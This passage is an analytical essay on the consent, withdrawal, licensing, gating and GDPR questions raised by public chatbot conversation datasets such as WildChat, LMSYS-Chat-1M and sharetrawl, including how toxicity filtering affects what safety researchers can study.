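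Using the non-toxic version is only a partial remedy, because Deshmukh and colleagues still found many erotic and explicit prompts in it.

Mistakes can also do harm, since a moderation flag or a match to a name may be wrong. When the right person's name appeared in Wen and Li's search results but the model gave a different answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. If a user's crime novel were wrongly flagged as planning a crime and the user were matched to the wrong name, an attacker could accuse a stranger of planning that crime.

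Safety researchers can avoid exposing some of this personal data by not republishing users' words. Deshmukh and colleagues paraphrased every example in their paper. WildJailbreak goes further by using model-written requests, which omit most personal details. Replacing users' words doesn't work for a test such as ToxicChat, which is useful because it contains what people actually typed.

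## What users agreed to and how the logs are released

Both teams relied on users' consent to publish their logs, but they asked for it differently. The details matter because later researchers can rarely cite any other permission.

### What users saw before they could type

WildChat's users had to agree twice. The first agreement was short and covered their messages, the chatbot's replies and technical details such as browser type and IP address. It let the team use this data for research, to improve its services and to develop new products, including commercial ones. The team could also share the data with third parties or publish it, and keep it for as long as necessary. The second agreement, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* calls the clearer of the two, was a pop-up that read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

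The purposes were so broad that they allowed almost any use, and there was no date for deletion. But anyone who read the pop-up knew that strangers might see the conversation.

Visitors to the LMSYS site had to accept the terms of use, and Zheng and colleagues treat this as consent to release the conversations. They mention no separate confirmation about publication. The terms described a research preview that collected users' dialogue, and prohibited illegal, violent, racist and sexual uses. Nearly 34,000 of the published conversations have a flag for sexual content, so many users either hadn't read the terms or didn't care about them, and may well have missed the part about data collection too.

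### Whether that was enough

*AI Fiction in the Wild* justifies its use of WildChat on the grounds that users explicitly consented and that there is an urgent need to know what people do with chatbots. It gives erotic content as an example of what the public would otherwise miss. About a tenth of WildChat's English conversations are sexually explicit, but recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such content. The companies may have counted it under a broader heading.

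Deshmukh and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify the totals companies publish. They consider public logs especially valuable while governments are debating AI policy and many researchers are worried about safety. This is a good argument for having some public logs, but it doesn't show whether these particular users understood what they were giving away.

Neither service required an account, and Ai2 stresses that WildChat's users gave no personal information to get access. The teams therefore had no names or email addresses to leak, but they also could not contact users about a new use of the data or a privacy failure. A user who wants a conversation removed has no login to prove they wrote it.

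*AI Fiction in the Wild* raises two doubts about its own justification. Some users may not have read the agreement or understood its implications, and even deliberately public writing can hurt someone if the wrong audience finds it.

Another objection is that users gave their data in exchange for access. Yan and colleagues call this "forced" sharing, although their complaint is mainly about the observer effect. People who could have used ChatGPT's own free version lost little by refusing, but refusing was harder for those who wanted GPT-4 and couldn't pay for it, or who lived where ChatGPT was banned.

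Users also could not know what researchers would later do with their conversations. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that linking conversations across IP addresses, as they did, goes a step beyond using the published data, though they did not try to identify anyone. A person who clicked OK in 2023 probably imagined someone reading a conversation rather than reconstructing months of their story requests.

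Ethics boards provide less of a check on this research than one might expect. Deshmukh and colleagues decided that their study did not need review, on the grounds that they never interacted with the users and the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. *AI Fiction in the Wild* did not seek approval either, because the data was already public. Maria Antoniak and Melanie Walsh worked on both papers, and Antoniak also co-wrote *Trust No Bot*, so some of the people defending the use of WildChat also documented how much personal data it contains. They clearly thought about the risks, but if public data needs no review, less careful researchers can skip it too, and the users' original click to agree has to justify every later study.

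Withdrawal is the weakest part of the arrangement. Deshmukh and colleagues partly addressed this by releasing only conversation identifiers and their own labels. Anyone who wants the text must fetch it from the official WildChat, where removed conversations are no longer available. The drawback is that two researchers who fetch the text a year apart may get slightly different datasets. *AI Fiction in the Wild* released the fiction conversations themselves, along with a website for browsing them. A user who had their conversations removed from WildChat would have to find this second collection and ask again.

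### People who appear in someone else's conversation

Most of the arguments for consent don't apply to people whom users wrote about. The journalist's source whose WhatsApp messages ended up in WildChat never saw the consent pop-up and didn't get free use of a chatbot in return. The only justification left is the public benefit, and the source had no say in whether that was worth the exposure.

A procedure for removing conversations doesn't help these people much, because they have no reason to think they are in the data. They could search the logs for their names, but if the cleaning software worked, it removed the names and left the stories about them. Masking protects them from casual readers but also makes it harder for them to find the conversation and object.

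*sharetrawl*, the collection of conversations from public share links, accepts removal requests from anyone who appears in a conversation, but the request must include the link. The person who created the link may have it, but a former partner they complained about probably doesn't.

### Children

Neither team required users to register, so neither had a record of their ages. Removing children's conversations would therefore mean guessing ages from the text. A few users state their age, but a request for help with fractions could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and a story narrated by a 14-year-old may have an adult author. Many messages are too short to contain a clue. A filter strict enough to catch most children's conversations would also remove many by adults who write about school.

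Sexual material involving children is a separate problem, because adults can write it too. *sharetrawl* runs an automatic screen for child-safety material before each weekly release. If the classifier returns a refusal instead of a judgment, the conversation is left out. If the check doesn't finish, the maintainers withhold the conversation until a later check clears it. For quarantined conversations, they keep only a coded version of the links and none of the text. This design is cautious, but the screen won't detect a child who is chatting about something harmless, such as a pet.

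### Licences and gates

Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licence, which set conditions on how people used the data. In June 2024 it switched to ODC-By, a looser, standard open licence for databases that requires little more than attribution. Hicke and Tomlinson list the extended collection, WildChat-4.8M, under the same licence. ODC-By covers rights in the database as a whole and expressly excludes privacy and data protection rights in the contents. A company may therefore comply with the licence and still break privacy law by using a conversation.

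The agreement for LMSYS-Chat-1M is stricter. People who download the data must not try to identify users or pass the dataset on, and the team can require them to delete their copies. This gives the team a way to follow up on a withdrawal, if everyone with a copy cooperates. *sharetrawl* has similar rules, allows only non-commercial use, and requires manual approval for each access request.

Gating, which means making people request access or accept conditions first, matters most for harmful content. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes unsafe conversations in its main release, but only the non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M is open to everyone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour in personal, chatty exchanges, searched this open version for opening messages that led chatbots to misbehave. It kept 322 real queries after removing duplicates and mistakes. Conversations in which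 a lonely user went on to talk about sex or self-harm would often be flagged as toxic, so the test probably lacks some of the exchanges in which a chatbot's behaviour matters most.

Deshmukh and colleagues used a newer model to label sexually explicit prompts among English prompts of at least 20 words. They counted fetish content and body humour as sexually explicit. Their figures can be used to estimate what the open version loses.

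| | Full version | Non-toxic version |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 2,560,447 | 1,697,403 |
| Explicit share | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Explicit prompts (calculated) | about 218,000 | about 56,000 |
| Story requests | 275,635 | 88,451 |
| Explicit share of story requests | 43.5% | 28.5% |

The filter removed about 863,000 prompts, but only about 162,000 of them (19%) were sexually explicit. Many of the others probably contained violence or insults, and some were harmless messages from conversations in which another message was flagged. About a quarter of the explicit prompts stayed in the open version. So the filter is a poor way to protect readers from sexual content. It also removes more than two-thirds of the story requests.

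The conversations most useful to safety researchers are the hardest to get. *sharetrawl* gives this as one reason it was created, stating that public datasets often redact harmful output and citing WildChat's full version as an example. That example is odd, because a third of the prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues took from that version are labeled toxic.

Gating is still reasonable because it may deter people browsing for embarrassing confessions, and serious research groups can apply for access and wait. The burden falls mostly on students and independent researchers, who may find it harder to show that their purpose is legitimate. Requiring approval also can't undo a leak once someone has the file.

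### Other ways to obtain real conversations

The alternatives to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each handle permission differently.

| Source | What the users did | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, non-toxic version | Accepted an agreement and a second confirmation | Anyone |
| WildChat, full version | The same | People with approved access |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Accepted terms of use | People who accept the dataset's licence |
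| *sharetrawl* | Created a share link | People with approved access |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Joined a paid study and handed over their data | The research team |
| Companies' production data | Used the product under its terms and privacy policy | Company staff |

Donors gave the clearest permission, because they knew which study they were joining and could decide after their conversations were over. The InVivoGPT team's promise not to share the histories is good for the donors but means nobody else can check the results. ShareLM, a browser plugin that Yan and colleagues cite, lets people volunteer their conversations for a common collection, but they may hold back the ones that safety researchers want.

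Companies' privacy policies can allow research on enormous numbers of conversations, as in OpenAI's replay work, but few users will have had any particular study in mind when they signed up. Unlike the public logs, these conversations stay inside the company, which protects users from public exposure but also lets the company decide which findings to disclose about its own product.

Share links fall between these cases. Yan and colleagues argue that users voluntarily created and shared the links, and that collecting them required no login or access to private accounts. They had ethics board approval, masked personal data and released ShareChat for non-commercial research only. Their argument is strongest for users who posted a conversation on a public forum and weaker for those who made a link to show a colleague, because creating a page that anyone with the address can open is different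 from inviting everyone to read it.

*sharetrawl* makes this difference more important because it searches much more widely. It took only 75,226 of its 244,484 links from ShareChat's list and found the rest through web archives, code repositories, social media, forums, WeChat articles and services that record web addresses submitted for security checks. A link sent privately could reach one of these services if the recipient's security software checked it, even if the author never posted it anywhere.

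When possible, the collection also records exactly where a link was found, such as a forum thread or a file in a code repository. This helps readers check where the data came from. Although the terms forbid trying to identify anyone, following the reference may lead straight to the author's account, without the writing analysis or web searches that have been used to identify people from anonymous text.

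*sharetrawl* handles withdrawal better than the older logs. A removed conversation is left out of the next weekly release, and the maintainers erase the earlier versions that contained it. People who have downloaded the data must delete any conversation they are told has been removed. The maintainers also publish a list of coded links, so an author can check whether a conversation was ever included without downloading the dataset. These measures help only authors who have heard of *sharetrawl*, and most probably haven't, since nobody asked their permission.

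It may nonetheless be more useful for some safety work. Claude labeled 483 of the conversations in it as cybersecurity and 326 as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The original flags in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M don't cover either category. Researchers who insist on explicit consent couldn't use these conversations.

### What European data protection law requires

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers researchers established in the European Union wherever the data came from, so it applies to a university in Paris that downloads the logs. It can also cover an organisation elsewhere that offers a service, even a free one, to people in the EU, but being reachable from Europe is not enough. Whether it applied to the American teams when they collected the logs is therefore debatable.

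The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. A conversation that contains its author's phone number is personal data no matter who holds it.

A hashed IP address is harder to classify. Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymised if linking it to a person requires additional information that is kept separately, and a hashed address usually fits this definition. IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone who knows the exact hashing method, including any secret value mixed in, can hash them all and look for a match. The team that did the hashing could do this, but an outsider without the secret value could not. A recovered address would identify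 only an internet connection, and finding the person might require the internet provider's records.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on this kind of situation in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could connect the codes to people. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data the same way as the GDPR.

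The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind it. But the Board's duty to tell people about recipients depended on the Board's own position when it collected the comments, and the Board knew who had written them.

Applied to WildChat, this suggests that opinions typed into the chatbot relate to the users who typed them, and that the main dispute would be over whether those users are identifiable. The team's duties at the time of collection would depend on what it could find out about users, and it had their original IP addresses. Someone who downloads the logs might be in Deloitte's position for a two-line question about Excel, but not for a cover letter with a full employment history. The comparison with Deloitte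 is limited because the Board sent its data to one firm, while Ai2 released WildChat publicly.

Whether a conversation counts as personal data can also change even if the file stays the same, because the test considers available technology. A conversation that nobody could realistically trace in 2023 may become personal data once an AI agent can identify its author for a few dollars.

If the logs are personal data, a researcher needs a legal basis for using them, such as consent. The GDPR allows people to consent to an area of research before its exact purposes are known. That supports WildChat's use of consent, although "research, new products and security" is much broader than an area of research. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, but WildChat's users consented with two clicks and would have to write to the team to withdraw. Where a service relies on consent, children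 under 16 need a parent's permission, though member states may lower the age to 13.

Researchers can instead rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to the people concerned. For health, sex life, political opinions and other sensitive subjects, they need a further justification, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the information public. These might cover what users reveal about themselves in a conversation published with consent or posted on a forum through a share link. They wouldn't cover a friend's diagnosis that the user typed in, because the friend neither consented nor published it. Researchers would then need another ground, such as an EU or national law permitting research on sensitive data.

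The GDPR makes allowances for research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer than usual. They need not inform every person in the data if doing so would take disproportionate effort, as it almost certainly would for a million anonymous conversations. They can also refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair the research.

These allowances come with safeguards. Researchers must use data that doesn't identify anyone if it would serve their purpose. A team training a moderation classifier has no obvious need for hashed addresses or browser details, and should delete them before it starts. A team counting how many people attempt jailbreaks needs to group conversations by user, but it could replace the published hashes with its own random codes and delete everything else it doesn't use.
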